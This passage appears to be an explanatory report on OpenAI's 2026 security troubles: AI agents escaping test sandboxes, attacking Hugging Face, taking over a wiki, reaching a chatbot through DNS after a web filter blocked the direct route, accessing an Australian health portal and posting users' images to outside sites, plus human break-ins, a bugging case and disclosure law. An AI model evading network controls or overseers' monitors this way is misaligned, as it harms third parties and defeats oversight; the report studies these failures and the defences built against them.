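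Forlini found OpenAI's account less technical than Hugging Face's, which included computer code and evidence from its systems. She also noted that OpenAI had left out the prompt, the instructions it gave the agents at the start of the test. The omission matters because OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Without the original prompt, outsiders cannot judge how much of the behaviour came from the model rather than from OpenAI's test setup.

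METR and Redwood published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May and June, the incident of 5 July or the response that began on 19 July. The analysis is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's management.

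CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI and its lawyers, also checked OpenAI's main findings. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings. Its report explains what the responders knew on each date, but gives little information about who could have stopped the tests or what pressure they were under to keep them running.

The report also covered only one chain of events, which did not include the agents' takeover of the German wiki. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). After they published their findings in September, OpenAI promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour. In July, OpenAI had said it knew of no other activity as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but this did not rule out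 smaller incidents such as the wiki takeover.

### The safeguards fail again in September

On 20 September another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, this time during training. It was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's web filter blocked the direct request. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent then got a question out through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and the chatbot replied that the capital of France was Paris.

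The answer was harmless, but the failure was serious because it closely resembled the one in July. OpenAI had again blocked the direct route but left open an indirect one through a service the agent could use. The company wrote that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that its monitors would detect any successful attempt.

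This time the monitors detected the escape, about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, so OpenAI noticed it much sooner than before. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three more minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going. Staff were confused about whether they should stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours later, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August for deciding on the most severe alerts.

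Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that further checks found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. The monitoring system had rated some of them less serious than OpenAI expected. In some cases, it had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that the agent had not got out. But a request can itself carry a secret out, so theft is possible even when the agent gets no useful answer.

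OpenAI responded by limiting DNS requests to an approved list of domains and record types. It also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should close the route. It had described two layers of network isolation in August, but it is unclear whether both were in place for this training run. If both were, neither covered DNS properly; otherwise, OpenAI ran a capable model before finishing the protections it had designed for such work.

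The company permanently stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again in tests. Kahn (2026) described this as the second such pause after the July incident in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI noted that the training had already penalised the agent's behaviour correctly. The agent did it anyway, which is a good reason to keep strong network controls even around models being trained to respect limits.

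Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". Approving only certain DNS requests closes only one route. The harder task is to list every service an agent can reach, find out what each of those services can reach, and repeat this whenever someone changes the system.

When OpenAI disclosed this failure on 25 September, it also gave an update on its review of past activity. It had notified dozens of outside organisations whose security controls its agents might have bypassed or whose services they had disrupted. Before the new safeguards, agents had in some cases sent training and test data to outside services. Most of this data did not come from users, but OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned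 Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had got most of the images removed. Sending out this data was a more direct failure to keep the company's data inside than the question about France.

Some incidents took months to come to light. On 18 June an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed personal data.

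### The position in December 2026

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, a newer version of Astra, by November, so the September pause did not stop new releases for long. But a release is weak evidence about the state of the research network, because a company can sell a model it trained before a pause. In September OpenAI set conditions for resuming the paused work but no date, and it planned to restart with a new training run rather than resume the one that had escaped.

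The review of earlier incidents was also open-ended. OpenAI was working backwards month by month from July, so each stage could uncover escapes older than those already reported. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August over the attack on Hugging Face, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could help explain why the tests continued after 27 June, which neither OpenAI's report nor the outside reviewers have explained.

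## Break-ins, staff warnings and a hidden recorder in 2026

People as well as AI agents got past OpenAI's defences in 2026. Outside researchers reached the company's internal code in July, and in October federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers over a recorder hidden in a conference room. Current and former staff told reporters that the company had dismissed their security warnings. These events tested the restrictions reported in July 2025: project tents, closer vetting, fingerprint locks, offline computers and blocked outgoing connections.

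### Hacktron reaches the code

Researchers at the security startup Hacktron AI began trying to break into OpenAI on 23 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents first escaped from their test environment. They used a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to approved security specialists. An older Claude model failed, but Anthropic released a more capable one that evening, and it succeeded by the next day, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article.

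Three researchers got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some internal systems, including the monorepo that holds most of the company's code. As proof, they had ChatGPT propose adding their team's name to a documentation file, but nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. The researchers said they stopped once they realised they could see sensitive material. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they did not study or download the source code, and that OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

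OpenAI blamed two faults, one at the supplier that hosts its public discussion forum and one of its own. It found that the researchers had made only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about its private code repositories. Its fixes included limiting what a forum login could do, which suggests that it had violated the principle of least privilege by giving these logins more access than a public forum requires.

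Project tents may have limited the damage. OpenAI says it stores its most sensitive code separately, but the researchers stopped before finding out whether the hijacked accounts gave access to that code too. They had already reached the monorepo, which is not divided into tents. One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said the break-in could also have given him full access to the company's Slack messages.

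The block on outgoing connections probably made no difference. The researchers read the code through ChatGPT and GitHub, which employees use over the internet, so they did not need to send anything out through the firewall around OpenAI's research computers. Vetting and fingerprint locks could not have helped either, because the researchers did not work for OpenAI or enter its offices.

Three people working for about three days is less effort than RAND allowed for the level 2 attacker, a lone professional hacker working for weeks. The researchers had privileged access to Claude, but the security firm ThreatDown found criminals selling access to similar accounts for as little as $800, well within the level 2 hacker's $10,000 budget. RAND set those budgets in 2024, and the same money now buys far more skill. A company that has not changed its defences since then may therefore have dropped a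 security level.

### "Pretty sad"

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a Slack channel shared with Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to The New York Times. Pedhapati said they felt that OpenAI was angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and the company awarded them $6,500.

Stuckey's first reaction was partly understandable, because the researchers could have reported the flaw without going as far as an employee's account and the company's code. But a report of a flaw in forum software might have looked minor, and by following it to the monorepo, they showed OpenAI how much depended on that software.

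Pedhapati also criticised the company for relying on other firms' software for critical work, asking, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" Replacing Slack would not necessarily make OpenAI safer, since its engineers could introduce new flaws and fewer outsiders would be looking for them. His criticism is stronger where a supplier's product connects to something valuable. OpenAI can keep using an outside company's forum if a break-in there would not give the intruder access to other systems.

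The Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In September it reported a flaw that could reveal a ChatGPT user's entire chat history to someone who had already compromised the user's device. Patrick Wardle, who works at the foundation, said the report languished in OpenAI's bug bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500, which Wardle considered low for such a serious problem.

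A slow reply is arguably worse for security than a small payment. Wardle knew people at OpenAI, but a researcher without contacts there might have given up or published the flaw before the company fixed it. OpenAI said it took all security reports seriously and had acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised.

### What employees had warned about

The Times article, published on 29 September, also reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

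The Times had seen the messages, so this evidence does not rest only on the employees' memories. Events in July also supported the warnings, since OpenAI's monitoring software was not running on the tests from which the agents escaped.

The employees said that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This division of work is normal at a large company, but it means that some of the executives who heard security complaints may also have been responsible for shipping products on time, as Brockman's job would suggest.

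The Reuters article of 3 November, which NDTV published, cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did with his memo in 2023, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the hidden recorder in October.

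The five people mainly complained about how much an ordinary employee could see in the monorepo. They also feared that a determined outsider could find the research notes OpenAI had kept on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI said it had since restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five agreed.

Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* notes that OpenAI closely guarded the workspaces showing its revenue and spending, so it was able to restrict access within Slack. Research notes deserved at least as much protection, because a leaked training method could help a competitor build a better model, while a leaked revenue figure could embarrass the company or help a competitor negotiate.

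Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. They said employees often modified these tools for their own experiments, and the company did not always check whether the changes had made them vulnerable.

This helps explain how a company with strict rules can still suffer a break-in. After a security team approves a sandbox, a researcher may add a connection that an experiment needs, weakening the protection without changing the written rules. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly, but did not say when the reviews began or how often they happen.

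The restrictions of 2025 addressed only some of these complaints. Tents addressed excessive access, at least for the projects they covered. Blocking outgoing connections helps contain a faulty sandbox only if the sandbox has no approved route to the internet, and in July it had one. Fingerprint locks and background checks are meant to keep the wrong people out, and they don't prevent trusted employees from having too much access.

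### What the monorepo holds

OpenAI and the anonymous sources disagree about how much a thief could learn from the monorepo. The company told Reuters that the monorepo did not contain all of its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told The Wall Street Journal that it was a large store of algorithmic secrets, which make the models faster and more efficient. They also said it was not thought to contain the weights.

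The disagreement is partly about what "critical" means. A method that makes training 5 per cent cheaper is an algorithmic secret, but OpenAI might not call it a critical detail of a model. Many such methods together could be very useful to a competitor. OpenAI could also have moved its most important work out of the monorepo and left older or less important secrets there.

*Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former OpenAI engineer and quoted in Willison (2025), gives some support to the anonymous sources. It describes a monorepo that held code by experienced Google engineers alongside throwaway notebooks (files that mix code with notes and results) by people who had just finished their doctorates. Such notebooks often record experiments. If researchers kept them there in mid-2025, the monorepo contained some research, though perhaps not the most sensitive, as well as the code for running ChatGPT.

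Hacktron's researchers avoided looking at sensitive material and said they could not be certain what the monorepo was for. OpenAI could answer its critics without revealing secrets, for example by having an outside auditor check which kinds of research remain in the monorepo and how many employees can open it, but it has not published such an audit.

The claim that the weights were kept separate has better support. OpenAI and the Journal's sources agree on it, and there is no public evidence that Hacktron reached the weights. But in 2024 Aschenbrenner had worried most about algorithmic secrets.

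### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer on the product team, on 9 October. The company fired him the same day.

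Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). They did not charge him with spying or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

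In the criminal complaint, the government alleges that he planted the device. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the room had no camera at the time, but that nearby cameras recorded him close to the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television. They also say that staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

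The device, which OpenAI called sophisticated, was a thumb-sized circuit board on sale for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. But prosecutors say Alfozan customised it and encrypted its memory card. They allege that he used his wife's account to get help from a chatbot. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the card.

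CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a memorandum in which prosecutors said the recorder was installed on 28 September. They said OpenAI's executives had met government officials in the room around that time. They also described WhatsApp messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, to come home and join a new AI project. They said he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares had vested.

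None of this establishes why anyone wanted the recordings. People in technology often receive job offers, and an offer from a royal does not make the recipient an agent. Prosecutors also left the motive open, arguing in a filing quoted by AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he had wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government or both.

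Todd Blanche, the attorney general, went further in public, calling the affair an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and linking it to the theft of intellectual property. William Pernik, one of Alfozan's lawyers, replied that the charge was about recording and that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". He said the alleged conduct was wholly out of character for his client.

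### Bail, new recordings and a January trial

Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, refused Alfozan bail on 19 October. Alfozan, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Tse asked whether Alfozan would be risking anything if the consulate repaid him.

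His lawyers attributed the trip to his upcoming parental leave and to immigration rules that barred his wife from staying in the country beyond 12 October. They said he had lived in the United States for years and had a citizenship interview in November. They said the electronic devices investigators found at his home monitored heating, water and the cat's litter box.

Prosecutors disclosed their most serious evidence on 23 November. They said Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article. They alleged that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and photographed a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal with another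 company. His lawyers described him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm, which seems to dispute his motive more than the existence of the recordings.

The new allegation also changes the timeline, because a device installed on 28 September and found two days later could not have recorded three weeks of meetings that month. If prosecutors are right about the recordings, Alfozan must have used another device or planted this one earlier. Prosecutors had already said that his phone contained a photograph of at least one other hidden recorder.

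The next day Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The previous week, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

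At the same hearing, however, the prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices. Dozens of the recordings captured meetings at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The two positions are compatible, because proving theft requires showing intent as well as possession. The government has not ruled out further charges. Its lawyers objected that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

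Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. The court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

### Security around the room

Antena 3 reports that OpenAI's staff found the recorder during a routine check. The company then used its own models to examine the device and identify a suspect. Searching rooms is an old security measure that the reports of July 2025 did not mention, but it found the recorder when the measures they described had not. If the recordings did begin weeks earlier, the search was less effective, because the device had gone unnoticed during that time.

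The locks are harder to judge. Prosecutors say that only executives and their assistants could book the room and that Alfozan had no authority to enter it, but booking restrictions don't physically keep people out. OpenAI reportedly uses fingerprint scanners in certain areas, but no public account mentions one on this room. If the allegations are true, either the room lacked the company's strictest lock or he was able to get through it. His later visit, after OpenAI had installed the camera, is weaker evidence about the locks, since the company may have wanted to see who came back for the device.

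A recorder can also get around project tents. Alfozan's job would have given him access to only some of OpenAI's projects, but executives discuss many projects in the same room. A recorder there could collect secrets from several tents, just as a thief could by taking over an executive's account.

Controls on outgoing data did not apply. Speech recorded at 32 kilobits per second is clear enough to understand and takes up about 14 megabytes an hour, so 160 hours would come to 2.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card in someone's pocket. If people talked throughout at 150 words a minute, a transcript would run to about 1.4 million words.

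Vetting probably could not have prevented the alleged bugging either. OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025, after it had begun screening candidates more closely. He had a degree from MIT and had worked at Meta for five years. A check could have found that a Riyadh investment firm listed him as a venture partner. An employer might reasonably ask about that, but it is not evidence of bad intentions. If the defence is right about his motives, there was no plot for a check to find.

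Internal access looks like a clearer weakness. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to ask about meeting rooms, executives' travel and meetings with Saudi officials, including related Slack messages. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that investigators also found he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". An engineer on the product team would not obviously need this information, although he may have had a reason that has not been made public.

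AI tools make such excess access more dangerous. An employee might have permission to open thousands of files he has never heard of, which gives them some protection because he doesn't know to look for them. An assistant that searches everything he can open removes that protection. Hacktron's researchers benefited in the same way when they used an employee's ChatGPT account to read the monorepo. OpenAI could limit the tool to what each person's work requires, or have it alert the security team when someone asks repeatedly about executives' meetings. The tool's records helped investigators afterwards, but there is no public sign that the questions raised an alarm before staff found the device.

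OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations, which the recorder was meant to capture.

### A sprint of more than 250 people

OpenAI began its largest known security effort in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and Hacktron's break-in. Reuters reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Brockman later said he told them, "Sorry, all your projects are on hold. You are now defending". He said they found and fixed serious problems.

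OpenAI wrote in *The defender’s window is closing* that more than 250 people worked across over 100 areas of its services. Their work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. On the first day they closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems. The teams started partly from existing reports, so OpenAI may already have known about some of them.

AI agents did much of the work. They searched OpenAI's code for flaws, tried to reproduce them in temporary copies of its systems, found the team responsible and wrote the fixes. People reviewed important changes. OpenAI has since made this process a permanent operation, which it calls the Defense Factory.

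| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 90.6% | Problems assigned to a team that accepted responsibility for them |
| 37% | Findings that duplicated another finding |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced on a running system |
| 0.81% | False alarms remaining after that test |
| 0.53% | Fixes that OpenAI had to undo |

The low rates of false alarms and failed fixes are encouraging, because engineers stop trusting a tool that wastes their time or breaks their software. The 19.5 per cent reproduction rate is harder to interpret. The flaws that agents could not reproduce may be harmless, but some could be real, because OpenAI had trouble building copies of its systems that worked well enough for the tests.

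OpenAI did not publish the total number of flaws, how many were serious or how many it had yet to fix. A rate of 0.53 per cent could mean one failed fix among about 200 or ten among 1,900. The figures also do not show whether it is now harder for an intruder to get in. To show that, the company would need to publish how far outside testers got before and after the sprint.

The sprint also showed that some fixes engineers had approved never reached all of the machines that needed them. Those flaws were officially closed, but an attacker could still have used them. OpenAI began checking the running systems as well as the code, a step companies easily neglect because approving a fix feels like the end of the job.

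In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman explains why the company was in a hurry. He argues that defenders have a temporary advantage because they can search their own code with the best models, while attackers have to rely on freely available ones that are a few months behind. When he tried this on his personal website, ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour.

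Hacktron's success weakens this argument. Its researchers used one of Anthropic's newest models, not a freely available one, and succeeded within a day of the model's release, so OpenAI had no head start over a competitor's customers. Those researchers were honest, but if criminals can buy illicit access to similar accounts, the advantage may last days instead of months.

Brockman's plan also includes least privilege and systems in which several independent controls must fail before a disaster can happen. These measures would help even if the head start disappeared, because they limit what an attacker can do with an undiscovered flaw. They would also help protect the Defense Factory, whose agents need access to a lot of code and to lists of unfixed weaknesses. Anyone who took it over could use that information to break into OpenAI.

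### Larger rewards for outsiders

On 2 November OpenAI increased the rewards in its bug bounty programme. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoint of the payment range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The basic maximum for an exceptional discovery stayed at $100,000, where it had been since March 2025, but bonuses can raise the total to about $172,000.

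In one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would previously have earned $6,500 and could now earn $51,577 with bonuses, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Hacktron had received the same $6,500 for a break-in that went further. OpenAI promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's, which news reports had mentioned in September, was too old to qualify.

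Higher payments may attract more skilled researchers, but they will also attract more bad reports. Clubic notes that the software project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. OpenAI offers a 15 per cent bonus to researchers who supply a reliable demonstration of the flaw. That should help its staff sort good reports from bad, although Wardle's report had merit and still languished because it received too little attention.

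The same day, OpenAI announced plans for another internal sprint with Cathedral Systems, which had said days earlier that it had broken into Anthropic's Slack channels. Hiring people with that experience is sensible for OpenAI, since an intruder read its staff's messages in 2023. OpenAI published the announcement after Reuters had asked it about the staff warnings, so the coming article may have influenced the timing.

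### Speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that AI companies can make security a priority. He wrote on X that, with competition so intense, their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. The problem he described is competitive pressure more than a lack of concern, since a company that slows down to protect its secrets may lose its lead to a competitor that does not, leaving it with less valuable secrets.

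His account is consistent with the emails the Times saw, in which executives cited the release schedule as a reason to continue the tests. The companies' finances add to the pressure. Reuters noted that extra security could slow AI development and complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. A serious theft could do the same to those plans, but it may never happen or may go unnoticed, while a delay is certain.

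OpenAI's later actions count against the strongest version of DePue's claim, because competition did not make them impossible. In August the company took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects, and it paused training after both network failures. On 28 September it said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. But OpenAI took these steps after the attack on Hugging Face had brought the company under intense scrutiny. The employees who warned executives months earlier, when slowing down would have been voluntary, got no extra protections.

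Elana Widmann, a spokesperson for OpenAI, rejected the idea that management had neglected security. She told Reuters that OpenAI was among the world's most targeted organisations and invested heavily in protection from insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". That description fits the search that found the recorder, but it fits the July break-in less well, because there is no public sign that OpenAI noticed Hacktron's researchers before they reported themselves.

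## Whether a breach like that of 2023 would have to be disclosed today

OpenAI would probably still have no duty to tell the public about a breach like the one in early 2023, in which an intruder read internal discussions of its newest model but took no weights or customer data. California and the European Union have since introduced reporting rules for large AI developers, but these mostly concern incidents that hurt people or that an AI model helps to cause. Data-breach laws protect personal information, not descriptions of training methods. The rule most likely to force a public announcement applies only to publicly listed companies, and OpenAI is not yet one.

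### California's definition of an incident

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI accepts that the law applies to it.

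A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

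The 2023 break-in fits none of these categories, because the intruder did not reach the weights, nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone. OpenAI would not even have to report the theft of its best model's weights if the thief only studied them or used them to build a competing product. A fall in the value of OpenAI's shares would not change this, because the law does not count lost equity as property damage.

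A reportable incident could also stay out of public view, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

The law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

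New York passed its own AI safety law in 2025, and Illinois passed one in 2026 that requires outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that created a state framework for independent AI auditing. An auditor might discover a break-in that OpenAI had no duty to report, but might not be free to disclose it.

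### What OpenAI must publish about its defences

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company works to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The law has no matching requirement for algorithmic secrets or staff messages, which the 2023 intruder could read.

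A company can leave out details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. It then has to explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, though a public lawsuit over its security could do it more harm by damaging its reputation.

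OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet this requirement and the European one. The framework lists weights, training data and customer data among OpenAI's critical assets, but not algorithmic secrets. The company promises to screen and train staff, watch for unusual activity on its systems and have outsiders test its defences. Some commitments are loosely worded. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" monitor and log grants of access to unreleased models, so it would be hard to prove a violation if it did not.

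OpenAI promises to investigate each incident, check whether any law requires a report and, if so, send one to the authorities on time. It also promises to consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Under this policy, OpenAI could again decide not to tell outsiders about a breach like that of 2023, as long as it first considered doing so.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, calls the framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that the new framework applies mainly to released models, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models OpenAI uses internally. This matters for security because a company's most valuable weights are often unreleased. The criticism is less convincing for the security chapter, which specifically covers unreleased weights.

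### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".

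Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo would be a difficult case. Security was not his job, but he worked on controlling advanced AI, so he might have qualified as a covered employee. He would also have had to connect weak security to a catastrophe, for example by arguing that a hostile state might use a stolen model for a major cyberattack. A warning that China would catch up with American companies would probably not have been enough.

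Directors probably count as people with authority over an employee, although this passage of the law does not mention them. The law does not protect an employee who gives information to outside researchers or a reporter, so it would not have covered sharing the planning document, which OpenAI treated as a leak.

If Aschenbrenner did qualify, the law could have helped him considerably in court. He would have had to show that his memo was probably a contributing factor in his dismissal. If a court accepted his account of how the earlier warning led to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him over the planning document anyway.

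Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates, and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, unless a report accuses them personally. A researcher could therefore warn the board anonymously if the warning met the law's definition of a danger or a violation.

California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected illegality. SB 53 makes that law more useful, because a company now breaks the law if it ignores its published framework. An engineer who discovered that OpenAI was storing unreleased weights unencrypted could report a violation. One who thought too many colleagues could read the monorepo would have a weaker case, because the framework makes no specific promise about that.

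### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect them and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI has signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

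The safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a company to decide which attackers its defences should stop. These must include at least dishonest insiders and an outside group equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with €1 million. This minimum is close to RAND's level 3. A company that meets it should easily be able to stop a lone hacker like the suspected 2023 intruder.

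The chapter lists many of the measures OpenAI has adopted or proposed, such as background checks, sandboxes, bug bounties and, where appropriate, confidential computing. It also lists periodic tests of employees' integrity and a register of every place where the company stores unreleased weights. Most of the detailed measures protect weights, but some, including multi-factor login and intrusion detection, apply to the company's networks generally and could have made the 2023 break-in harder.

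These duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. GPT-4 would almost certainly be exempt today, so the security chapter would apply to a similar breach only if the intruder read about a newer model.

A company that has signed the code must report "a serious cybersecurity breach" to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The duty applies only if the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the breach. Some of the messages in the 2023 breach were about GPT-4, but there is no sign that the model helped the intruder get in. OpenAI would probably not have to report the same break-in today.

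The code might cover a breach like that of 2023, because it counts the theft of weights "or associated assets" from secure storage as a kind of breach. It does not define associated assets, and a regulator might include design notes. But a Slack channel open to the whole company is hard to describe as secure storage.

The answer could change if the intruder used AI. If a criminal broke in with Claude and read code through ChatGPT, as Hacktron's researchers did, and caused serious damage, Anthropic and OpenAI might both have to report it, because their models would have contributed. If someone stole the same secrets without AI, OpenAI would be less clearly required to report it.

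An incident may be worth reporting even when it is unclear whether it has to be. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. The code does not require the company to publish the report.

### Ordinary data-breach law

Agent Liability EU notes that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives companies 72 hours to tell regulators about a breach of personal data. The law exempts breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It also protects employees' data, so a breach like that of 2023 might have to be reported even though it involved no customer data.

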